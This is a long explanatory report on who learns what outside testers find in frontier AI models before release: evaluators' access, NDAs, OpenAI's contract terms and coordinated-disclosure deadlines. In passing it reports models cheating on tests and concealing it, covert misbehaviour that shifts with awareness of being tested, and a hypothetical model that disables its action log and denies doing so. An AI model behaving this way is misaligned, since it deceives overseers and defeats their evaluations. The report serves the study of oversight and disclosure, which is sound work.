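# Who learns what outside testers find in AI models before release: confidentiality, disclosure and government access

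## How outsiders test a model before release and who hears the results

In partner testing, a developer lets certain outsiders test an AI model before releasing it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists test dates starting in August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, about seven months before its launch. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting outsiders examine unreleased models.

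A finding is anything a tester learns, such as a score, a transcript, a working technique, or a judgement about risk or safeguards. Some findings appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Others stay with the developer's staff. Developers, evaluators, security researchers and governments disagree about who else should hear findings, and how soon.

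### The testers and their access

A few specialist evaluators do much of the outside testing. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can finish unaided and looks for signs that a developer could lose control of it. Apollo Research looks for deception, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests whether a model knows biology that could help someone build a weapon. Developers often use several evaluators at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as testers it had worked with. It said assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

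The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, considers outside help particularly useful in classified fields, where a company may have neither the data nor the expertise to test its own product.

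Individual experts do narrower jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked a panel of specialists to try their own biology scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The panel scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help someone with the specialists' own training. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to learn how they fail. Red-teamers mainly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request.

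Customers and distributors also get early access to models, for commercial reasons as much as for safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it quoted the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal software firm, on how the model had handled complex legal tasks in the firm's early testing. Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest investor and sells its models through the cloud, had more than 70 experts red-team GPT-5 across several checkpoints. A firm in that position is hard to classify because it does safety work and also has a product to prepare.

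Some outside assessors review a developer's tests without testing the model themselves. OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, by training it further. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for criticism. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

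Testers' access to the model varies a good deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort it into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word, or permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals.

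Black-box access can still include more than the version of a model that a company plans to release. OpenAI offers testers that version by default, but when the question requires it, the company also supplies "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer any request, harmful or not. These help testers distinguish what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. OpenAI has also given several testers the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported receiving, among other things, the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and reports of incidents inside OpenAI.

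Access to a model's reasoning matters because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on the o3 model. When researchers deleted the passages in which o3 speculated that it was under evaluation, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers need permission to edit the reasoning to run that experiment, and even reading all of the reasoning can miss test-awareness. Anthropic's own analysis of its Mythos Preview model found written signs of test-awareness 0.8% of the time, while probes of the model's internal activity found unwritten signs 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to see internal activity too.

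In the autumn of 2026 some outside testers began working inside AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before launch is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Under one of these, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research is working inside the company for four months. The access fell short of the "employee level" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*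 (2026) also noted. Embedded testers will still see far more than a team that can only log in to a model for a week, and so will have more to keep confidential.

### Five kinds of finding

A capability score is the most familiar product of a test. METR's best-known score, the 50% time horizon, is based on software tasks for which METR has estimated how long a skilled human would need. A model attempts all the tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. Such a score is almost no help to an attacker. Rivals, customers and investors care a lot about it because it ranks a product that is not yet on sale, and governments care when the skill is hacking or biology. The score can also mislead people who hear it without context. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests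 that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

The developer's safety team needs the exact wording of a reusable jailbreak to fix the flaw, but a criminal could use the same wording. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about the by-products of deep testing, such as custom training data and known gaps in the filters that screen prompts and answers, which could help an attacker if a tester stored them badly. Once the developer fixes the flaw, the jailbreak's wording loses most of its value for misuse. How long to wait before disclosing it more widely therefore depends on how fast the developer can fix the flaw, if it can fix it at all.

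Evidence of deceptive behaviour is awkward mainly for the developer. A transcript in which a model hides its mistakes may frighten customers who are about to let the model run their software, and it clearly matters to regulators, but it does not teach readers to build a weapon. Such evidence is also easy to misread, because a headline would leave out most of the testers' reasoning. METR saw a tendency to cheat and conceal misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, and also learned of it from OpenAI's own incident reports. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI was catching and sharing overt misconduct, it would probably catch worse. A later model with a cleaner record might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

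Outside testers sometimes find weaknesses in a company's systems rather than in its model. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several novel vulnerabilities. The details would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Those systems exist partly to monitor the company's own AI agents, so an agent that learned where the gaps were could also exploit them.

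Testers learn commercial information even when they aren't looking for it. An invitation to test suggests that a launch is near, and a skilled tester with grey-box access can work out a model's size from its word probabilities. Anthropic counts computing and training information as commercially sensitive. Little of this information bears on safety, but competitors would pay for it, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six internal levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and the policy covers both developers' secrets and METR's relationships with developers.

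### GPT-5, from first checkpoint to release

METR's test of GPT-5 shows how these findings accumulate over weeks and arrive close to release. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from miclchen, who credits them to METR but gathered the list with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) confirms the test and its methods but doesn't give the exact dates.

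During the three weeks, METR ran its software tasks on GPT-5 and used an AI monitor to read the model's reasoning. The monitor helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it flagged many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters that no outsider could test, such as whether the company's internal results contradicted METR's. OpenAI attested that they did not. METR concluded that modest further development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from AI that greatly speeds up AI research or from AI that survives on its own outside human control. It also assessed whether a model might sabotage work inside the company that built it. The preliminary results came six days before the launch, which left enough time to write a system card but probably not to change much in the model. METR published its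 own report after OpenAI reviewed it.

*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* gives a fuller timeline of the next test. METR received a checkpoint on 4 November 2025. On the 5th, it received a version with visible reasoning and sent its checklist. A second checkpoint arrived on the 7th, and answers to the most critical questions arrived on the 10th. On the 11th, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run the tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft on the 14th. Although the test took ten days, METR relied largely on results from the last two or three.

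Some tests in 2026 were shorter still. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, UK AISI had three working days with it and CAISI had one week. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, but declined to give a formal assessment because it judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time. Anthropic reported this in the system card, so the public learned that Apollo had reached no conclusion. SecureBio had eight days, from 2 to 9 April, to test two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work.

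### Who hears what

OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information without permission. OpenAI also reviews what they write before they publish it. Developers may also ask for redaction, the removal of passages from a report before it goes to a wider audience. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers this.

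An embargo, a term from the press, is an agreement to keep information within a named group until a set date or event, such as a launch. In software security, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or a deadline.

The table sets out the usual pattern as it stood in late 2026.

| Recipient | What it normally receives | When | Route |
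|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Scores, transcripts, working jailbreaks, draft reports | During the test and before release | Directly from the tester |
| Executives and board | Conclusions that bear on the decision to release | Before release | From the developer's own staff |
| Other testers | Known weaknesses, if the developer passes them on; otherwise published results | During their own tests, or at release | Through the developer |
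| Governments | What their own institutes find; other testers' results mostly in published form | Days or weeks before release for their own tests; at release for the rest | Their institutes' access to the model; the system card |
| Rival developers | Published results, apart from occasional joint exercises | At or after release | System card and testers' reports |
| Distributors and early customers | The model itself, and whatever their own trials teach them | Before release | Commercial agreement with the developer |
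| Public | A summary of the tests, and sometimes a tester's fuller report with redactions | On release day or later | System card; the tester's website |

The row for executives and boards has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI has written that outside assessments help inform its release decisions, but the contract excerpts it has published don't describe any way for a tester to reach the board if the safety team withheld a result.

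Rivals occasionally hear more than the table suggests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings, as VentureBeat reported. METR acted as a go-between for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported privately to each company, and each approved the non-public details about itself before the joint report came out.

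The table has no row for bystanders. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test machines connected to the internet. The three organisations were not party to any testing agreement, but they had a stronger claim than most to be told what had happened.

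Six views compete over who should control all this:

- The developer should decide what is disclosed, since the model and its secrets are its own.
- Testers should tell the developer first and publish after a deadline, as researchers do with flaws in software.
- A closed circle of companies should hear first, so that they can prepare defences before attackers learn of the problem.
- Governments should hear first and in confidence, because some findings bear on national security.
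- The law should require developers to report certain findings, whatever their contracts provide.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

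## The view that the developer should decide what is disclosed

OpenAI has made the fullest public case for letting the developer decide what is disclosed, and in November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. It wants testers to publish work that advances the understanding of safety, but it reviews and approves each publication first to protect confidential information and catch factual errors.

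### The case for confidentiality

Much of the case for letting the developer decide is that a company will show a tester more if it can trust the tester to keep quiet. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, OpenAI supplied unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of its safety monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the institute could probe individual parts of the system. Somebody planning an attack would learn a lot from that material, and OpenAI probably would not have handed it over without a promise of secrecy.

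Developers also want to protect trade secrets. A tester who repeats a company's own experiment may need techniques or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that perfect replication may be infeasible for that reason. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using internal red teams where intellectual property or legal concerns make outside testing impractical. On this argument, a company that could not rely on confidentiality would often do without outside testers. The same paper adds that red-teamers often have research or business interests, so early access to a model may give them an unfair head start.

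AI Lab Watch, a blog that pressed developers to give more outside evaluators access, acknowledged that sharing models early raises the risk of leaks about product features, release dates, capabilities and misbehaviour. Misbehaviour differs from the others because customers and regulators have a good claim to hear about it.

Some findings, such as jailbreaks, are dangerous in themselves. Ahmad and colleagues call for information controls, strict access rules and responsible disclosure to keep such findings from spreading. The Frontier Model Forum urges similar care with documents that describe safeguards in enough detail to help someone defeat them.

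Finally, a developer can correct mistakes that a tester has no way of spotting. For example, OpenAI warned METR about a possible bug in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test. If METR had published its numbers as soon as it had them, they might have been wrong. Testers can also check OpenAI's work, because OpenAI shows them its summaries of their work before the summaries appear in a system card.

These are good reasons, but they justify different powers. A developer needs to see a draft and have time to reply to correct errors, and it needs the power to remove revealing passages to protect a jailbreak or a trade secret. Neither purpose requires a veto over a whole report or over a tester's conclusion that a model is unsafe. OpenAI's published clauses give it much more control than these purposes require.

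### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

The excerpts come from more than one agreement. The tester is a "Supplier" in two of them and a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in the third, and some of the definitions differ. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, and they leave out much of each contract, so a tester's position depends partly on unpublished clauses. The supplier terms and the researcher terms lead to different results, so they need to be discussed separately.

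Under the supplier terms, a tester may use its work for non-commercial research, teaching or academic publication, but must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. The tester must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure, even if it contains nothing confidential. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its grounds for refusing.

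**Confidential information** covers what a tester learns about OpenAI's business, products and technology, as well as the "Supplier Work Product" and the terms of the contract itself. The excerpts do not define work product, but it presumably includes the transcripts, scores and reports that the tester creates. A tester's own conclusion would then be confidential as soon as the tester reached it. Because the contract terms are also confidential, a tester could not freely explain to readers what it had agreed to leave out, though OpenAI has eased that problem by publishing the excerpts.

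The supplier terms exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, information the tester already had, and information the tester received from someone entitled to share it. They do not exempt findings that matter to public safety.

OpenAI's confidential information includes its "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product a tester creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date, so a release after the test can lift this particular restriction. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", and a developer may save many checkpoints of a model and release only one. Findings about the unreleased checkpoints could therefore stay confidential.

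Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends two years after information is disclosed, except that trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. If the tester made the finding itself, it is unclear when the finding was "disclosed". The two years could start when OpenAI granted access to the model or when the model produced the relevant output. The published supplier terms have no time limit. When OpenAI recruited experts for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it warned them that projects might "remain confidential for an indefinite period", though it added that it had published many red-teaming findings itself.

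**Disclosure required by law.** The researcher terms let a tester disclose what a law or court order requires. The tester must make "diligent reasonable efforts" to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. The supplier excerpts have no such exception, though the full contract may well have one. Even if it does not, a private contract cannot release a tester from a court order.

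### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI gives a tester a checkpoint on 1 March 2027. The tester finds that when a task goes badly, the model switches off the log of its actions and then denies doing so. OpenAI trains the model further and releases a later checkpoint on 1 May, but never releases the March one.

The finding is confidential from the start and remains so after the May release. Under the supplier terms, the March checkpoint is still an unreleased snapshot. The researcher terms allow a tester to publish results from the version that OpenAI has made generally available, but expressly exclude results from any other version.

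The tester would be better off if OpenAI had released the March checkpoint itself, because the researcher terms would then arguably allow publication without approval. A supplier would still need approval, whether or not the model is public. OpenAI has described its practice in stricter language than the researcher terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI treats results from the pre-deployment period as subject to an NDA or prior approval, and it mentions no exception for a checkpoint that later becomes public.

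A tester's most practical option is to repeat the test on the public model. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators may publish without its approval if they test the deployed model independently. If the May model also switches off its log, the tester can report that. If the extra training fixed the problem, the tester will have nothing to report, and the public won't learn that OpenAI's training had produced such a model. Worse, the training may have taught the model to hide the behaviour. The second test would then find nothing, and the March result would be the best evidence that something was wrong.

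Even the second test might breach OpenAI's supplier terms, which forbid a tester to use confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI. Read strictly, the clause could stop the tester from using the March finding to decide what to look for in May. OpenAI may never have meant it that way, but a cautious lawyer would raise the possibility.

Neither set of published terms lets the tester volunteer a warning to a regulator. The researcher terms allow disclosure if a law or court compels it, but an official's informal request would probably not be enough. Whistleblower laws may protect some people who report anyway.

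No exception allows a tester to tell a rival developer about a flaw found in OpenAI's model, even if the tester also works for the rival and suspects that its model has the same flaw. The researcher terms exempt information that people with no access to OpenAI's secrets develop independently. A separate team could therefore look for the flaw in the rival's model, provided that nobody had told the team about it.

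The tester needs OpenAI's written approval to tell the public about the misbehaviour. Under the researcher terms, it could instead wait until about March 2029, if the waiting period starts when it receives the checkpoint. A description of the misbehaviour is probably not a trade secret, although details of the training that caused it might be. After two years, the report would be useful mainly to historians and researchers, because customers would have moved on to newer models.

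OpenAI could give permission on the day the tester asked, but the published clauses contain no procedure for urgent warnings, so the tester would depend on OpenAI's judgement of how urgent the warning was. In August 2026, after models had strayed onto the open internet during tests by UK AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to outside testing. It said the review would include clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents, but did not mention changes to confidentiality terms.

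### Other developers' terms

Other leading developers have published much less. The Future of Life Institute compiled the best comparison, using company documents and survey answers. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so later changes are missing. The last column of the table covers bug bounties, in which a company rewards outsiders who report flaws, usually in products already on sale.

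| Developer | Terms for testers before release | Terms for bug bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also writes its own summary | NDA; participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it |
| OpenAI | Pre-release results need approval; OpenAI has the final say on the system card | In the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, an NDA on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
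| Google DeepMind | The company summarises the findings and has the final say on the summary | Researchers choose when to disclose, but Google expects notice; dangerous disclosure may forfeit the reward |
| Meta | Not public; its system card summarises Apollo Research's findings | Researchers must give Meta reasonable time to investigate before they publish |
| xAI | Not public | Confidential until the report is closed; model behaviour is out of scope |

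Anthropic's terms look close to OpenAI's, but it is impossible to tell how close without the contract. "Review" could mean a chance to comment on a tester's findings or a right to refuse disclosure, which would let Anthropic block a conclusion it disliked.

Google DeepMind has described only its own summaries, which it calls "high level", and has not said whether a tester may publish a separate report. In Google's bug bounty, by contrast, the researcher controls when findings are published. Anyone can probe a product that is already on sale, and those who have signed no agreement can publish what they find. Before release, a tester needs Google's permission to see the model, which gives the company much more power to set terms.

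Meta named several outside testers of its Muse Spark model, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, but the index found no information on their freedom to publish. Even less is known about xAI, which was one of four companies that did not answer the 2026 survey, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A year earlier, xAI had apparently told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release, which would mean there were no terms to disclose.

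Generous publication terms do not guarantee disclosure, as the Chinese developer Zhipu AI shows. In the 2025 survey it appears to have selected several publication arrangements, including a promise to reproduce an independent report in full, but it declined to name the testers. In the 2026 survey the company, now called Z.ai, said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its GLM-5 model.

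Testers also have secrets to protect. An evaluator's questions lose their value if a developer stores them and later trains a model on them. Google DeepMind told the institute that it does not log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers, although some testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same protection on request where it is technically feasible. Some testers also want their results kept private, and OpenAI gave certain government tests by CAISI and UK AISI as examples in its survey answer.

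### Customers with early access

Contracts for early customers are even harder to find than contracts for evaluators. In an older version of its standard commercial terms, Anthropic warned customers that pre-release services came "as-is" and were unsuitable for production use. That protects Anthropic if the product fails, but it does not settle what a customer may reveal about the failure. The agreement under which the legal software firm Harvey tried GPT-6 Astra does not appear to be public, and neither do agreements with early customers of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

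The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in software. Gizmodo, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that there were about 50 organisations and that Anthropic had made users sign confidentiality agreements. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* also described a nondisclosure agreement that had kept findings inside the programme since its launch on 7 April 2026.

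Anthropic disputes part of that account. Its spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). However, the agreements under which partners received the model did include confidentiality protections. The spokesperson said the partners had asked for these at the outset because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. This is plausible, since a bank would not want to announce that it had just found vulnerabilities in its own systems. But the protections had the same effect on people outside the programme, regardless of who had asked for them.

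In May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. This included sharing with regulators, maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public, as long as partners followed the norms of responsible disclosure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argued more broadly that no entity should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, American Banker reported.

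The case partly supports the developers. It shows that customers sometimes want secrecy more than the developer does, and that Anthropic could relax the terms within about six weeks when wider sharing would help defenders. But the findings at issue were mostly software flaws that Mythos had helped partners find. Reports of the new terms do not make clear whether a partner could publish evidence that Mythos itself had behaved badly.

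### Approval and suppression

A company that reviews a draft for accuracy will also notice whether the draft embarrasses it. OpenAI's supplier terms let it withhold approval without giving a reason, so it could block a draft on either ground. It could also delay approval until after the launch. Even if OpenAI never does either, a tester who expects to need approval may soften a conclusion before sending the draft.

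The developer can publish what it likes from the test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its system cards contain excerpts that it and the tester have agreed on or written, and that OpenAI has the final say on the content. Sometimes it publishes only its own summary. Testers see the summary beforehand and can point out errors, but it is harder for them to object to what has been left out.

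OpenAI replies by pointing to its record. It has approved METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on the earlier o1 model and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5, and it published the contract excerpts voluntarily. METR has since published findings unfavorable to the company, such as the cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol's score unreliable. A company intent on suppressing bad news would have had an obvious reason to block such findings.

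OpenAI adds that it never makes payment depend on a test's results. It offers all its assessors compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline. This policy prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but testers still have an interest in being invited back. A firm that earns its living from such work wants more of it, and a nonprofit that takes no fee still needs early access. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having neither financial ties to it nor a material commercial dependency on it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought payment limited the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also criticised other companies for revealing little about testers' freedom to publish.

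The approved reports are evidence that OpenAI does not routinely suppress findings, but they cannot rule out occasional refusals. If OpenAI refused a report, the tester's work would remain confidential, as would the contract that allowed the refusal, under the supplier terms. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had approved every request or turned down the two most alarming ones. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many reports testers submitted, how many it refused and how long it took to answer. It could also let every tester tell readers when the tester has withheld a conclusion, a right that METR has negotiated for some of its work.

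## The view that findings should be published after a deadline, as in software security

Security researchers and software companies fought for years over who should control news of a flaw. They compromised on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder gives the product's maker a limited time to fix the flaw and then publishes it, even if the maker objects. This gives the maker much less power than OpenAI's contracts give OpenAI. Several AI researchers want a similar rule for AI models.

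### From private report to public notice

The process starts with a private report that describes the flaw in enough detail for the maker's engineers to reproduce it. The maker acknowledges the report, and its engineers check whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do. If it is real, they write a fix, test it and send it to users. The maker, the finder or both then publish a notice explaining what was wrong and what users should do.

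The main international standard on vulnerability disclosure is ISO/IEC 29147, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO 2018) wrote for companies that choose to practise disclosure. It covers how to receive reports and how to tell users about fixes, while a companion standard covers the steps in between. ISO confirmed in 2024 that the 2018 edition remains current, but registered a project in October 2025 to replace it. The new scope extends to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", which would include people who find flaws as well as makers. A further report from ISO (2022) applies the same stages to flaws that affect several makers at once.

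The best-known deadlines come from the people who find flaws or pass reports on. One such go-between is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff check a report, decide whether to take the case and then try to contact the maker (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*). They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they take the case, they normally publish after 45 days, even if no fix exists. CERT/CC introduced this rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC 2000), and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still states it in nearly the same words.

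Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers twice as long, 90 days, to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. It added this wait in 2021 to give users time to install the fix, according to The Record's *Google’s Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). Some private firms set their own terms, as VulnCheck does in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

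| Who sets the deadline | Normal deadline | Extra time | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, fixed or not | Negotiable in unusual cases | May publish sooner |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | 14 days if a fix is on its way | 7 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | None | 7 days |

Project Zero announced a trial of earlier notice in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now names the company and the product and gives the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The trial addresses a delay in the supply chain. A chip maker may fix its driver promptly, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker builds that fix into an update. With earlier notice, the phone maker knows to ask the chip maker for the fix.

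### How a deadline changes the bargaining

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let software makers choose when a flaw would be published. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The makers had little reason to hurry, because the flaw stayed secret until the two sides agreed on a date.

With a deadline, the findings are published if the tester and the maker cannot agree. A maker that wants more time has to ask for it, and Google's Project Zero grants 14 extra days only if the maker commits to shipping a fix within them. The threat of publication works because the team rarely extends the deadline, having done so in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in computer processors.

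Google's Project Zero publishes the details of an issue when a company declines to fix it, reasoning that an issue the company does not regard as a security flaw needs no secrecy. Google says that companies have assessed its reports much more carefully as a result.

A publication deadline works only if the finder is free to publish. Project Zero mostly studies products that anyone can obtain, so it does not need the maker's permission. VulnCheck refuses to take part in disclosure programmes that forbid publication, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effect of an NDA before they report. A partner tester has usually signed an NDA before seeing the model, so a deadline has force only if the contract contains it. METR might be able to insist on such a clause, since developers like to cite its work, but a small firm that needs the contract probably could not.

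### Evidence that deadlines speed repair

The best-known study of makers' behaviour is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They estimated that if a maker had not yet patched a flaw, disclosure raised its chance of releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

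That is a large effect, but it comes from observational data, and finders do not choose at random which flaws to make public. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted figures the researchers had shared for 2001 to 2003. In that simpler comparison, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. One possible reason is that finders took the worst flaws to makers privately and makers rushed to fix them. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, but the contrast shows how much the result depends on such adjustments. The data are also more than 20 years old, and they measure the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of publication.

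Google's Project Zero provides more direct evidence on deadlines. From February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, to July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, and only 60 became public without a fix. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it issued security updates. Google chose these examples and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Google also acknowledges that some makers put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower fixes for flaws that others reported.

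The newest figures look similar. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 flaws reported in 2026 that makers had fixed by 3 November. The median fix took 42 days, and all but three took 90 days or less. These figures make the makers look a little faster than they are, because they leave out more than 40 flaws that were still open and within the deadline. Six others were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. Google had known about two of the Pixel flaws for 231 days, so a deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix even when the finder works for the maker.

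### Deadlines under strain in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, described maintainers overwhelmed by reports in April. People with little expertise could now find real flaws, but they could just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Many of the maintainers who had to separate the real reports from the false ones were volunteers working in their spare time.

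Some maintainers began to doubt that secrecy was worth the effort. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list in April that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. In May, Alan Coopersmith, another maintainer, wrote that others facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree. ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, objected that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and had not been told that any was invalid or a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quoted a message in which ROI AI argued that publishing early would help attackers and put more time pressure on the maintainers.

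There are good reasons both to shorten the deadline and to lengthen it. If several people will find the same flaw within days, a 90-day wait mainly protects attackers who already know about it. But a volunteer with hundreds of reports to check needs more time than before. It is also harder to justify withholding details after a fix is released, because language models can now work backwards from a patch to an attack in about half an hour, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In that article, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day model relies on outdated assumptions, such as that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it.

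AI developers have nevertheless adopted deadlines when they are the ones reporting flaws. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy for flaws that its Mythos model finds in other companies' software. The software's maker gets 90 days, which can be extended by 45, before the flaw must be published. The first reports went out on 7 April, so the first deadlines fell in early July. Anthropic does not accept a comparable deadline for most flaws that outsiders find in its own models.

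### The proposal to extend the practice to AI

The most developed proposal for AI is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues from Stanford, MIT and about a dozen other institutions. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts.

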